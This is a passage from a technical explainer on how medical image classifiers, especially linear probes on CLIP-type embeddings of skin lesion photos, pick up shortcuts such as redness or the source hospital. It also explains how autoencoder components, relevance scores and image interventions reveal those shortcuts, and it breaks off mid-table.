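Real embeddings contain more than one sign of disease. If the example includes a second lesion sign that is also right 80% of the time and is independent of the other two features, the two lesion signs have a combined weight of 2.77, so they outweigh redness when they agree. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.8% on the original collection, and from 10% to 67.2% at the hospital where the link is reversed. The same artefact can therefore be a severe problem with one encoder and a modest one with another, depending on which other signs of disease the embedding contains.

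When two features are equally reliable, the usual penalty on large weights favours the one that moves the embedding further. If redness moves it five times as far as a lesion sign does, redness needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score. The penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, so it is 25 times smaller for redness. This could give a colour cast, which changes every pixel, an advantage over a small patch of blue-white veil.

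A linear probe can perform surprisingly well on crude features. Xu, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Efficacy of Foundation Embedding Models in Healthcare*, trained logistic regressions on embeddings from 80 encoders to separate malignant from benign lesions. Some of the encoders were untrained networks with random weights. On the HAM10000 images, probes on these networks had an average AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.925 for two encoders built for dermatology.

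An untrained network has learned nothing about skin, so its embeddings probably capture little beyond coarse colour, brightness and layout. Some of that information is legitimate, since melanomas tend to be larger and darker than moles. But the untrained networks did much worse on Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. There they averaged 0.603, against 0.799 for the dermatology encoders. Crude features may be unusually informative in HAM10000, where almost all the images from one camera system show benign lesions. The comparison is confounded, however, because HAM10000 also gives a probe 15 times as many images to learn from and includes repeated photographs of the same lesions.

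### The confounded ISIC splits

Yang and colleagues tested probes on five confounded splits that they built from real skin images in ISIC. In a confounded split, a feature goes with one class in the training set and with the other class in the test set. For the hospital split, all the malignant training images came from one of two hospitals (Barcelona or Vienna) and all the benign ones came from the other. The pairing was reversed in the test set.

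The other four splits did the same with the patient's sex, age (30 or under against 70 or over), body site (head against arms and legs) and skin tone (the lightest type on the Fitzpatrick scale against types III to V). Each had between 1,800 and 2,800 training images and between 260 and 600 test images, half of them malignant, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Yang and colleagues built the splits to test KnoBo, a classifier restricted to concepts from medical documents, and also ran ordinary classifiers for comparison.

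One was a linear probe on the frozen WhyLesion-CLIP encoder. Another was the same encoder after fine-tuning, which means that training could change all its weights. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, first on validation images with the same link as in training and then on test images with the link reversed:

| Feature linked to the diagnosis | Probe, same link | Probe, reversed | Fine-tuned, same link | Fine-tuned, reversed |
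|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 86.0 | 69.7 | 92.0 | 69.0 |
| Age | 92.7 | 60.7 | 95.0 | 61.3 |
| Body site | 90.2 | 37.2 | 94.8 | 38.3 |
| Skin tone | 90.8 | 65.8 | 96.9 | 59.2 |
| Hospital | 100.0 | 27.1 | 99.2 | 10.0 |
| Mean | 91.9 | 52.1 | 95.6 | 47.6 |

The most striking result is in the hospital row, where the probe made no errors while the link held, then got nearly three-quarters of the test images wrong. Harder images could have lowered its accuracy towards 50%, but not to 27.1%. A classifier that does that much worse than guessing must be relying on a feature whose link to the diagnosis has reversed. The same applies to body site, where both classifiers scored under 40%. The results for sex, age and skin tone are less clear because accuracy stayed above 50%, and harder test images could explain some of the drop.

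"Hospital" here means every difference between the two sets of pictures, including their framing, their lighting and the redness that is linked to malignancy in one set and to benign lesions in the other. The result shows that a frozen embedding can contain enough information about where a picture was taken to override the information about the lesion, but it doesn't show which of these differences the probe used. The probe still scored above the 0% it would have got by following the hospital alone, so it must also have picked up some signs of disease.

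These splits are deliberately extreme. The training data contained no exceptions to the link between hospital and malignancy, so a classifier could not learn from them to tell the two apart. The researchers also kept the version of each classifier that scored best on validation images where the link still held, which is normal practice but here favors reliance on the shortcut. Ordinary collections contain many exceptions, so a probe trained on them should lose much less.

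On average, the probe's accuracy fell by 39.8 points and the fine-tuned encoder's by 48.0. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which can adjust more weights to fit the shortcut. The skin results support this only weakly. Nearly all of the probe's advantage on the reversed test images comes from the hospital and skin tone splits, and the fine-tuned encoder did very slightly better on age and body site. DenseNet, an older type of network also trained in full, lost 40.3 points, almost the same as the probe. The chest X-ray results fit the explanation better, with losses of 64.5 points for the probe, 72.4 for DenseNet and 79.7 for the fine-tuned encoder.

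### Raising the link by degrees

In real collections, the link between the label and the shortcut is partial, so it helps to know how a classifier changes as that link strengthens. The best data on this come from pathology, where the images show tissue under a microscope. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) trained logistic regression probes to recognise tissue types from the embeddings of 20 frozen encoders. They repeated the training with increasingly strong links between the tissue label and the medical centre that supplied the sample. They kept the number of training images and the share from each class and each centre the same, and changed only how classes and centres were combined.

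They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when label and centre are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two balanced yes-or-no features, V is twice the rate of agreement, minus 1. Redness in the two-sign example agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time, so V is 0.8. Yang and colleagues' splits have a V of 1. In HAM10000, V for the link between the MoleMax camera system and the absence of melanoma is 0.27, though it can't get very high there because melanomas are rare.

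Suppose that, in the two-sign example, redness has no link to diagnosis in the test pictures. As long as redness is less reliable than the lesion sign in training, the classifier uses the lesion sign and scores 80%. Once V passes 0.6, it switches to redness and its score drops abruptly to 50%.

Real probes can use many graded features. For each probe, Grisi and colleagues took the above-chance accuracy it had when there was no link and calculated the average share of it lost as V rose from 0 to 1. The two-sign classifier would lose 40% on this measure.

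They published exact figures for four more encoders that take in a whole microscope slide at once. The probes had to tell cancerous from benign prostate biopsies, with slides from two centres. On a balanced test set from the same centres, the probes lost 24.5% with Prov-GigaPath, 18.9% with TITAN, 7.8% with PRISM and 6.5% with MOOZY. The probes and training slides were equivalent in all four cases, so the differences come from the embeddings.

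On breast cancer tissue, a simple nearest-neighbour method could identify the medical centre from any of the 20 original encoders' embeddings with at least 91% accuracy, and the tissue type with at least 92%. Knowing that the embeddings contain both is little help in predicting which one a probe will use.

Grisi and colleagues therefore compared distances. For each image they took the average distance $d_{\text{same tissue}}$ to the five nearest images of the same tissue from another centre, and the average distance $d_{\text{same centre}}$ to the five nearest images of different tissue from the same centre:

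$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{\text{same centre}} - d_{\text{same tissue}}}{d_{\text{same centre}} + d_{\text{same tissue}}}$$

A positive margin means that tissue matters more than the centre in that part of the embedding space. On the breast cancer images, the typical margin ranged from 0.20 for the best encoders to −0.44 for Hibou-L. With Hibou-L, images of different tissue from the same centre were typically less than half as far away as images of the same tissue from another centre, but the nearest-neighbour method still identified the tissue 97% of the time.

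Across the 20 encoders, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 with how well probes kept their accuracy on three sets of tissue images. This fits the account of weights given above, in which logistic regression needs only small weights to use a feature that moves the embedding a long way. But the correlation comes from a small group of encoders that differ in many other ways.

In tests at a new centre, the rank correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.85. For the prostate slides, the loss with Prov-GigaPath shrank from 24.5% to 10.7%, and MOOZY's probe did slightly better with a link in its training data than without one. Images from a new centre may have neither of the two appearances that the probe learned to use, so a test there can miss a shortcut that would cause serious errors in a clinic whose images include both.

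### Whether training on text protects against shortcuts

Captions rarely mention watermarks or lamp settings, so an encoder trained to match images with captions might learn to ignore such features. Palepu and Beam (2022) tested this idea on chest X-rays in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*. They chose a symbol for each of five findings and stamped symbols onto 90% of the training images, leaving the radiologists' reports unchanged. On nine out of ten stamped images, the symbols matched the patient's findings, and on the rest they stood for findings the patient didn't have.

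Palepu and Beam trained one network on the labels and a CLIP-type model on the images and reports. To see whether the networks could unlearn the symbols, they then trained both further on about 2,200 labelled X-rays without any. These are the average AUCs on 234 test X-rays:

| Model trained on stamped X-rays | No symbols in test | Symbols match the findings | Symbols reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
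| Trained on labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Trained on labels, then on clean images | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Trained on reports | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Trained on reports, then on clean images | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Training on text does better in the last column, especially after further training on the clean images, where the gap is 0.012 with text and 0.648 without it. Palepu and Beam claim only "some resilience", and the third row supports their caution. Before training on any clean images, the model trained on reports had an AUC of 0.165 with the symbols reversed, far worse than guessing. Its encoder had learned the symbols, which no report mentioned, because they correlated with the diseases that the reports described. Training on text made the shortcut easier to unlearn. A linear probe on a frozen encoder doesn't get that benefit, because the encoder is never trained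 on the clean images.

Yang and colleagues started both the probe and the fine-tuned network from WhyLesion-CLIP, so the frozen encoder's smaller average loss in their splits is evidence about freezing the encoder. It can't show what the captions contributed, though it is sometimes taken as support for image-text training too.

A CLIP-type model can classify an image without a probe by comparing the image's embedding with the text embeddings of phrases such as "melanoma" and "benign mole". This is also a linear classifier, applied to embeddings scaled to length 1. Its weight vector is the difference between the two text embeddings, whereas a probe's weights are learned from labelled images. Any difference in how much the two classifiers rely on shortcuts must therefore come from how their weights were obtained.

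Dreyer and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They looked for pictures that CLIP wrongly matched with a class name, and sorted the causes into 76 cases of words with two meanings (such as "crane", the bird or the machine), 78 compound nouns, 21 cases of writing in the picture and 57 misleading visual features. They also added 50 misleading features that other researchers had found in ImageNet. They then measured how well each method separated real members of a class from the misleading pictures.

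Text prompts did better than linear classifiers on the misleading visual features, and worse on ambiguous words and writing. The second result is partly due to selection, since the researchers found those cases by looking for errors that text prompts made. They found the 57 visual features the same way, which should have put the prompts at a disadvantage and makes their better results there more impressive. The 50 added features favored the prompts, because they are quirks of ImageNet, which the linear classifiers had been trained on.

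A longer description of the class raised the AUC by 0.135 for words with two meanings, but barely changed it for visual shortcuts (−0.001).

Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, favour linear probes over text prompts. They found that CLIP's text embedding for "a photo of a camel" was closer to pictures of deserts without camels than to pictures of pastures, so the prompt's embedding also reflects a background. They also trained linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings to recognise 29 attributes of faces, such as glasses, that were linked to gender in the training data. For more than 25 of the 29, accuracy was above 75% even in the worst combination of attribute and gender, so the embedding held enough information for a linear classifier to overcome the shortcut. But Dai and Joshi had to know everyone's gender and give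 extra weight to the rare combinations during training, which is not done for an ordinary probe.

These findings are compatible because text embeddings and probes learn from different data. Text embeddings reflect links that are common on the web, such as the one between camels and deserts, and these links can cause many errors. On Waterbirds, a test that pastes land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds, Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP with text prompts was right 74.5% of the time overall but only 51.3% of the time for the worst combination of bird and background. A probe learns its weights from one set of labelled images, so it will also pick up links that exist only in that set, such as the one between reddish pictures and benign lesions in a hospital's archive. A text encoder has had much less opportunity to learn that link.

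For skin lesions, though, text prompts on a general encoder are hardly a usable alternative. Yang and colleagues found that OpenCLIP with text prompts averaged 36.1% on the same five skin lesion datasets, slightly below the 37.9% expected from guessing. A linear probe on the same embeddings averaged 81.2%.

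## Finding which image features the classifier uses

Researchers who suspect that a classifier relies on redness can redden some photographs and check whether its output changes. Identifying which features to test is harder. Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand but still could not explain how their networks classified images in which the lesion was hidden. Several groups have since built methods for finding features inside a trained model that affect its output.

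### Why heat maps miss a tint

The most familiar tool is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its estimated effect on the output. It works well for an artefact that sits in one place, such as a text marker in the corner of an X-ray. But Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that a property like overall brightness cannot be traced to particular pixels. The same is true of a colour cast.

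Suppose a photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. A reddish cast over the whole picture lowers the melanoma score by 1, and an irregular lesion that fills a tenth of the picture raises it by 1. If each effect is divided evenly among the pixels it covers, the cast contributes −0.00002 per pixel and the lesion contributes +0.0002. The two effects cancel out in the score, but the lesion is about ten times as prominent as the cast on a map of per-pixel contributions. A viewer would conclude that the classifier had relied on the lesion.

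A heat map also gives only one number per pixel. If it highlights the lesion, it can't show whether the classifier is using the lesion's colour, border or texture.

### Splitting the encoder's output into components

Dreyer and colleagues looked for features in the vector that the encoder computes, where a tint covering the whole picture might correspond to a single direction. The individual numbers in that vector are awkward to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated things. So the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions picked from a very large stock. Each direction is called a component. If $x$ is the vector for one image, then

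$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{30{,}000} a_j v_j + b + \varepsilon$$

The vector $v_j$ is the direction of component $j$, scaled to length 1. The component's activation $a_j$ is the amount of that direction in the image's vector. The vector $b$ is the same for every image, and the error $\varepsilon$ is the part of the image's vector that the sum does not reproduce.

The first half of the autoencoder computes an activation for each of the 30,000 components, keeps the 64 largest, and sets the rest to zero (the top-k rule, with $k = 64$). The second half multiplies each remaining activation by its component's direction and adds the results to produce a rebuilt vector. Training adjusts both halves so that this vector's direction matches the original's as closely as possible.

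The autoencoder therefore has to represent each photograph with about 0.2% of its components. It can do that well only if the components match patterns that recur across many photographs. People can often recognise such patterns, but this isn't guaranteed, because the training doesn't reward components for being understandable.

Dreyer and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the ISIC collections of 2019, 2020 and 2024 without using any diagnoses. They did not have to list the features in advance, so the autoencoder could pick up artefacts that no one had thought of. If they used every image, however, more than four-fifths came from the non-dermoscopic 2024 collection, and many of the learned features may describe things that never appear in a dermoscopic image.

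The researchers measured the quality of the components on everyday photographs, using a general CLIP model and ImageNet. Of the 30,000 components, 17,455 were active on at least 20 images. For most of these, the images that activated the component most strongly were not very similar to one another. But this similarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of activation, so the strongest components tended to be the easiest to interpret. The components also covered a wide range of content, with 5,363 different labels. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data, gave fewer than 500.

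### Naming a component

Each component is initially a numbered direction with no description. To find out what a component responds to, an auditor collects the images that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. Component 2703, for example, responds to red tint.

That is impractical for thousands of components, so Dreyer and colleagues automated a first guess. They put the top images for component $j$ through a CLIP-type model and average the embeddings to get a vector $m_j$. Then they compare $m_j$ with the text embedding $t$ of every label on a prepared list:

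$$\text{match}_j(t) = \frac{m_j \cdot t}{\|m_j\|\,\|t\|} - \frac{m_j \cdot t_{\text{empty}}}{\|m_j\|\,\|t_{\text{empty}}\|}$$

The second term is the similarity to an empty caption. If a component's top images had a similarity of 0.27 to "shades of red", 0.24 to "smooth border" and 0.20 to the empty caption, the two labels would score 0.07 and 0.04, and the component would get the label "shades of red". Subtracting the same value for every label doesn't change which one has the highest score, but it helps identify components that fit nothing on the list, because their best score will be close to zero or negative.

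### From activation to relevance

A strongly active component may have no effect on the output. The direct way to find out is to set its activation to zero and see how much the output $y$ changes. Dreyer and colleagues call this change the component's relevance and estimate it from the slope of the output:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the activation rises. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the output changes when the activation goes from zero to its actual value. One backward pass through the final steps of the model gives the derivatives for all the components at once, whereas deleting components one by one requires a new calculation for each.

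For a linear probe, the formula becomes very simple. Suppose the probe reads $x$ directly and has its own constant $b_0$, so that its score is $s = w \cdot x + b_0$. Substituting the sum of components for $x$ gives

$$s = \sum_j a_j\,(w \cdot v_j) + w \cdot b + w \cdot \varepsilon + b_0$$

and therefore

$$R_j = a_j\,(w \cdot v_j)$$

Each component contributes exactly its activation times $w \cdot v_j$ to the score, because the score is linear in each activation. The activation depends on the image, and $w \cdot v_j$ depends on the classifier. If $w \cdot v_j$ is −0.4 for a red component, an activation of 2.5 lowers the image's score by 1. This would lower an estimated probability of melanoma from 0.50 to 0.27.

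The term $w \cdot \varepsilon$ is the part of the score that comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and it isn't attributed to any component. An auditor could therefore inspect all 30,000 components and still miss a shortcut contained in that error.

The actual set-up is a little more complicated, because the autoencoder works on the vector as it leaves the encoder's last transformer block. Two steps come between that vector and the probe. The encoder first subtracts the vector's average and rescales the result to a standard length, an operation called LayerNorm, and then multiplies it by a matrix to get the final embedding $e$. Dreyer and colleagues worked out the slope for a cosine similarity with a text embedding. Putting a linear score into the same derivation gives

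$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|\tilde x\|}\,\big(w \cdot e_j - c_j\, w \cdot e\big)$$

A tilde marks a vector with its average subtracted, $e_j$ is the embedding that component $j$ would produce by itself, and $c_j$ is the cosine of the angle between $\tilde v_j$ and $\tilde x$. The formula neglects a small constant in LayerNorm. The subtracted term accounts for the rescaling, which fixes the overall length, so a larger share for one component leaves less for the rest. When $c_j$ is small, the formula reduces to the simple one, apart from the scale.

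### Testing the relevance scores by deletion

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance predicts the effect of removing components, using 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. The output they measured was the similarity between an image and its class name in a general CLIP model. In the deletion test, they set the ten most relevant components to zero one after another and recorded how fast the similarity fell. In the insertion test, they started with every component at zero and restored them in order of relevance. A good ranking should make the similarity fall quickly in the first test and recover quickly in the second.

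Ranking components by activation times slope did well in both the deletion and insertion tests. Ranking by activation alone did worse, as did the Logit Lens, a popular method that measures how well a component's direction matches the text embedding and ignores how active the component is. Multiplying the Logit Lens score by the activation worked about as well as activation times slope for deletion but often less well for insertion. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several steps between zero and the actual activation, performed about as well overall as activation times slope, but with the ten steps used here it needs roughly ten times as much computation.

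When the researchers ranked components by their average relevance over 500 random images, instead of images of the class in question, the ranking got much worse, and the plain Logit Lens did best. Average relevance for melanoma images may therefore be a poor guide for a clinic with a different mix of patients.

These tests used text prompts and everyday photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about a melanoma probe. A linear score should be easier to approximate than a cosine similarity, which is mildly reassuring. But deleting a component changes the vector, not the photograph, and the resulting vector may not correspond to any possible photograph.

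### The red and pink components

When Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to their melanoma probe, two of the most influential components, with average relevance of 4.9% and 2.8%, encoded a red or pink tint in the background. Another of the top components for the non-melanoma class was labelled "smooth border", which is a valid reason to call a lesion benign. Because the ranking includes both real signs and artefacts, someone has to sort them.

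The percentages seem to be shares of the total relevance of all the components. With 64 components active, an equal share would be 1.6%. The red component has about three times that, and the pink one nearly twice. The remaining components account for the other 92.3% and may well include shortcuts that nobody has recognised yet.

In the red-tint experiment, accuracy on melanomas fell by 20.6 points, although redness has a share of just 4.9%. A feature that contributes modestly to the score can change many labels if many scores are close to the threshold, and the experiment added a lot of red. The share therefore doesn't measure how many diagnoses redness decides or how much it reduces accuracy.

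The average also hides how much the red component varies between images. Its mean activation was 1.17, with a standard deviation of 0.65. These values imply that the component was active in at least 76% of the images, so it works more like a measure of redness than a detector of unusually red images.

Relevance compares an image with a version that has none of the component, although such images are rare. With the invented value of −0.4 from above, the component would lower an average image's score by 0.47 and the score of an image with an activation of 2.5 by 1.00. Only the difference of 0.53 helps the probe tell the two apart, since its constant can make up for the 0.47 that both lose. A component that is nearly always active can therefore account for a large share of the relevance while doing little to distinguish images.

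Conversely, an autoencoder can split one visual property across several components, as it seems to have done here with red and pink. The share of any one component then understates the property's importance, and the true total is hard to know without finding all of them.

Dreyer and colleagues also proposed two rules for flagging suspicious components automatically. One picks out components that have high relevance but match none of the expected labels. The other compares a component's relevance in a new image with its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over reference images of the same class, and flags it if

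$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

The second rule uncovered the misleading ImageNet pictures described earlier. Neither rule is sure to catch a tint. "Shades of red" is a reasonable description of a lesion, so it could easily be on the list of expected labels. And if the reference set contains many reddish benign images, high relevance for redness is normal there and $z$ stays low. A person has to look at the images to see that the red is in the surrounding skin.

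### Red skin in a fully trained network

Many of the same researchers had found a similar shortcut a few months earlier in a different kind of classifier. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) examined a VGG-16, an older type of image network, trained on ISIC 2019 to separate melanoma from other lesions. The network had no frozen encoder, and they studied its own neurons instead of components from an autoencoder.

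For each of the 512 neurons in the last feature layer, the researchers took the 20 test images that activated it most and cropped them to the part the neuron responded to. They embedded the crops with WhyLesion-CLIP, averaged the embeddings, and picked the closest label from a prepared list. The list covered the ABCDE signs, features of other skin diseases, and known artefacts. To estimate each neuron's relevance, they passed the output score backwards through the network and divided it among the neurons at each layer.

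Some neurons matched real signs, such as a blue-white veil for melanoma and a regular border for benign lesions. Others matched red skin and blue band-aids, and the network used both as strong evidence for "other". Neurons for measurement scale bars were slightly more relevant for melanoma.

These directions fit the data. Rane and colleagues report correlations in ISIC 2019 of 0.22 between red colour and ordinary moles and 0.18 between rulers and melanoma. In the SemanticLens test set, none of the images with red skin or band-aids showed melanoma. A probe on a frozen encoder and a network trained end to end both associated redness with harmless lesions, which suggests that the shortcut comes from the image collection and doesn't depend on one type of model. However, the two studies share a research group, a collection and WhyLesion-CLIP, so their agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

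The neuron labels are only moderately reliable. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues tested such labels on networks for everyday images. They generated pictures of each label and compared how strongly the neuron responded to them with how strongly it responded to pictures of other labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels for a VGG-16 averaged between 0.39 and 0.64, depending on which list the labels came from, while random labels averaged between 0.18 and 0.24. The labels were therefore well above chance, but for many neurons another label on the list would have fitted better.

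### Starting from words instead of components

With an autoencoder, researchers find directions first and then try to name them. Janizek and colleagues developed a method called Visual Concept Ranking that starts with the names, using up to 20,000 common English words plus dermatology terms, and then finds directions for them. They designed it for models that take in images and text and produce text, and tested it on two versions of OpenFlamingo.

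The method has four steps:

1. A CLIP model scores every image in a collection against every word.
2. For each word, a linear regression learns to predict those scores from the internal activations of the model under study. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $v_k$ for the word.
3. For each image, the method computes how fast the log-probability of the answer "malignant" rises as the activations move along $v_k$. The average over all images is the word's importance.
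4. The whole procedure runs again on resampled versions of the collection, and a statistical test keeps only the words whose importance differs reliably from zero. With 20,000 words, the cut-off for the p-value is 0.0000025.

This took 60 to 90 seconds on 328 skin images with one graphics card. The third step would be even easier for a linear probe, because the slope of its score is $w$ for every image, so the importance of a word is $w \cdot v_k$.

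Some audits, such as one that Kim and colleagues built on MONET, correlate image features with a model's output. Such an audit can make a model appear to rely on an artefact that is merely correlated with the diagnosis in the audit images, as with the pasted microscope artefact described earlier. Janizek and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem.

The researchers tested this with drawings of simple shapes. In the training images, one feature appeared in every positive example and no negative ones. A second feature appeared in 10% of the positive examples and 90% of the negative ones, so the model could learn to use it as evidence for "negative". In the audit images, the researchers reversed this correlation, so the second feature appeared in 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones.

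Visual Concept Ranking gave the second feature a negative importance in 92% of 60 tests, compared with 18% for a correlational method. Both methods were almost always right about the first feature, whose link had not changed. The researchers assumed that a negative sign was correct for the second feature because of how they had built the training set, but a model could instead have learned to rely on the first feature alone, since it was perfectly reliable.

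In a separate set of 800 measurements, the importance scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured effect of each feature on the output. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed on the other two pairs, which concerned position (left or right, top or bottom), something heat maps show well. When the training and audit images had the same links, the correlational method did slightly better than Visual Concept Ranking, so the added complexity helps only when the auditor's images differ from the training data, as medical images often do.

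A CLIP-type model puts text and images in the same space, so one can try to translate the probe's weight vector $w$ directly into words by approximating it with a combination of text embeddings. In one attempt with a melanoma classifier, the combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with $w$. Even with the best possible scaling, it would account for only 1% of the squared length of $w$. A list of sensible medical terms obtained this way may therefore have very little relation to the features the classifier uses.

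### Accounting for correlated features

Auditors who already have a list of artefacts and images labelled for each one often use concept probes, which are linear classifiers each trained to detect one artefact. But these probes produced the false alarm about the microscope artefact.

Rane and colleagues' alternative, ICON, analyses all the labelled artefacts and the diagnosis together. It first uses partial least squares to find combinations of labels that vary in step with combinations of the layer's numbers. For each pair of combinations, it then adds the original labels one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. It attributes to each label only the variation that the label explains and the earlier ones did not. It counts any remaining variation separately as unexplained.

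Rane and colleagues trained ten networks with the microscope artefact pasted onto between 0% and 90% of the melanomas. The share of assignable variation that ICON attributed to the artefact at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. They also tested each network on images with and without the artefact to measure its effect on accuracy, which was 7.0 percentage points at the 90% setting. By comparison, the red and pink components had a combined share of only 7.7%, but this was associated with a 20.6-point drop. The two shares are different quantities and the two tests changed the images in different ways, so neither share can be converted into an expected loss of accuracy.

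When redness and diagnosis vary together, ICON assigns all the variation they share to the one with the larger weight. This reduces false alarms, but it could also make a real shortcut look smaller than it is. ICON also can't discover an artefact that nobody labelled. With nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer that Rane and colleagues examined in the clean network, and about 55% at its output. A sparse autoencoder can at least suggest what that unexplained share might contain.

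### When the label is wrong

Janizek and colleagues ran Visual Concept Ranking on OpenFlamingo with photographs of skin lesions. The words that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura", which is bleeding under the skin. When the researchers looked at the images that scored highest for either word, they saw blue and purple biopsy ink. An auditor who read only the list of words might have accepted "purpura" as a medical finding.

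Other labels were also misleading, though less dramatically. "Hair" lowered the probability of "malignant", but its top images showed scalps, and the top images for "collar", "neck" and "teeth" showed lesions on the face or neck. Even in the drawings of simple shapes, the researchers had expected "empty" to work for hollow outlines, but the word that worked was "loops".

Looking at the top images corrects some of these mistakes, but images that share one property tend to share others. The reddest photographs in ISIC may come disproportionately from one clinic or one camera, so a component that responds to them could be tracking the redness, the clinic or the camera. To tell which, researchers have to change the redness of an image and nothing else.

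Janizek and colleagues describe their method as a way to generate hypotheses. They then added ink dots to skin images and swapped the backgrounds, and the model's output changed as predicted. Rane and colleagues also recommend follow-up tests for ICON's findings.

Such tests don't always agree with the relevance scores. In the SemanticLens study, red skin was evidence for "other" according to the scores, so adding red should have made the network more accurate on lesions that weren't melanoma. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy on those lesions by over 20%, even after they had removed the neurons linked to artefacts. The paper's text may have swapped the two classes by mistake, but if it hasn't, the relevance scores were wrong about which class red skin favoured.

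## Measuring reliance by changing an image's colour

An image intervention is a deliberate change to one property of a picture, made to see how the classifier's output responds. As explained earlier, if a change moves a picture's embedding by a vector $d$, a linear probe's score changes by $w \cdot d$. For a change $T$, such as adding red, researchers get $d$ by running the original picture $x$ and the altered picture $T(x)$ through the encoder:

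$$\Delta s = w \cdot [f(T(x)) - f(x)] = \|w\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $d$ and the weight vector $w$. The reaction depends on how far the embedding moves and on how much of the probe's weight lies in the direction of that movement. Suppose that $w$ has length 10 and the tint moves the embedding by 0.5, at an angle of 100 degrees to $w$. The score then falls by 0.87, which lowers an estimated probability of melanoma from 0.60 to 0.39. Two probes on the same encoder can react very differently to the same tint, because they share $d$ but have different weights.

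Unlike the relevance scores in the previous section, an image intervention also captures any effect carried by the autoencoder's reconstruction error. However, $\Delta s$ includes the effect of everything that $T$ changes in the image, including unintended changes.

### The red-channel test

Dreyer and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the WhyLesion-CLIP embeddings of 3,629 melanoma images, a random 80% of those in ISIC 2019, and 4,000 images of other lesions. They then altered the test photographs. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, and they changed only the red one:

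$$\text{red}' = \max[\min(\text{red}\,(1-\delta),\,1),\,0]$$

Setting $\delta = -1$ doubles the red value, and $\delta = 0.2$ reduces it by a fifth. The minimum and maximum keep the result between 0 and 1, so doubling changes every red value of 0.5 or above to 1.

Doubling the red lowered the probe's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%, so it missed 401 of every 1,000 melanomas instead of 195. Its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, which reduced false alarms from 319 to 172 per 1,000 of those lesions.

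Dreyer and colleagues report that accuracy on melanomas dropped by 20.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so chance can't explain the change. Their training set left about 890 melanomas for testing, and treating the two accuracies as coming from separate samples of that size gives an error of 2.1. But the same melanomas presumably appear in both conditions, so a paired calculation should give a smaller error, about 1.4 if every label that changed went from "melanoma" to "not melanoma".

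They also tested reduced red, but gave exact figures only for added red. On a logarithmic scale, cutting red by a fifth is only about a third as large a change as doubling it, so a smaller effect from reduced red would not show that the probe is less sensitive to reductions.

### A shift towards "not melanoma"

Accuracy averaged over the two classes fell only from 74.3% to about 71.4%. The colour change therefore mostly shifted scores towards "not melanoma" in both classes, with a smaller loss in the probe's ability to tell the classes apart.

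An AUC would separate the two effects, since shifting every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Dreyer and colleagues report only accuracies for this test, but one can estimate a rough AUC from them by assuming that the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread. On that assumption, the change lowered the average melanoma score from 0.86 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.25 above it, and the average score for other lesions from 0.47 below the threshold to 0.95 below. Both groups moved down by roughly half a standard deviation, and the distance between them shrank from 1.33 to 1.20 standard deviations, which corresponds to a fall in AUC from about 0.83 to 0.80.

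A pure shift would also have lowered accuracy, because it leaves the threshold in a worse place between the two groups. If the AUC had not changed and melanoma accuracy had still fallen to 59.9%, the mean accuracy would have been about 72.9%. So nearly half of the three-point fall could have happened without any loss of discrimination.

If every photograph at a clinic had the same red cast, the clinic could undo most of the damage by lowering its threshold. A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem when the cast varies from one photograph to the next. Under the same assumptions, a reddened melanoma would score higher than an unaltered non-melanoma lesion only about 70% of the time. An AUC calculated only on reddened pictures would not reveal this problem, so a good test should also rank reddened melanomas against unaltered non-melanoma lesions.

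Overall accuracy could be a misleading warning sign, because it could rise even as the probe misses more melanomas. If the probe had the same accuracies on the 95 melanomas and 508 other lesions in the PROVE-AI study described earlier, adding red would raise its overall accuracy from 70% to 79% while doubling the number of missed melanomas from about 19 to 38.

### Lesion or background?

Dreyer and colleagues describe the red tint as a background artefact, because the photographs that most activated the red components had reddish backgrounds. But their test reddens the lesion as well as the background, so it can't confirm that the background is responsible.

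In fact, it may change the lesion more. The table gives a worked example with two made-up pixels. Lightness is the CIELAB colour scale's $L^*$ value, which runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and roughly matches human perception.

| Pixel | Red, green, blue before | Red after | Lightness before | Lightness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
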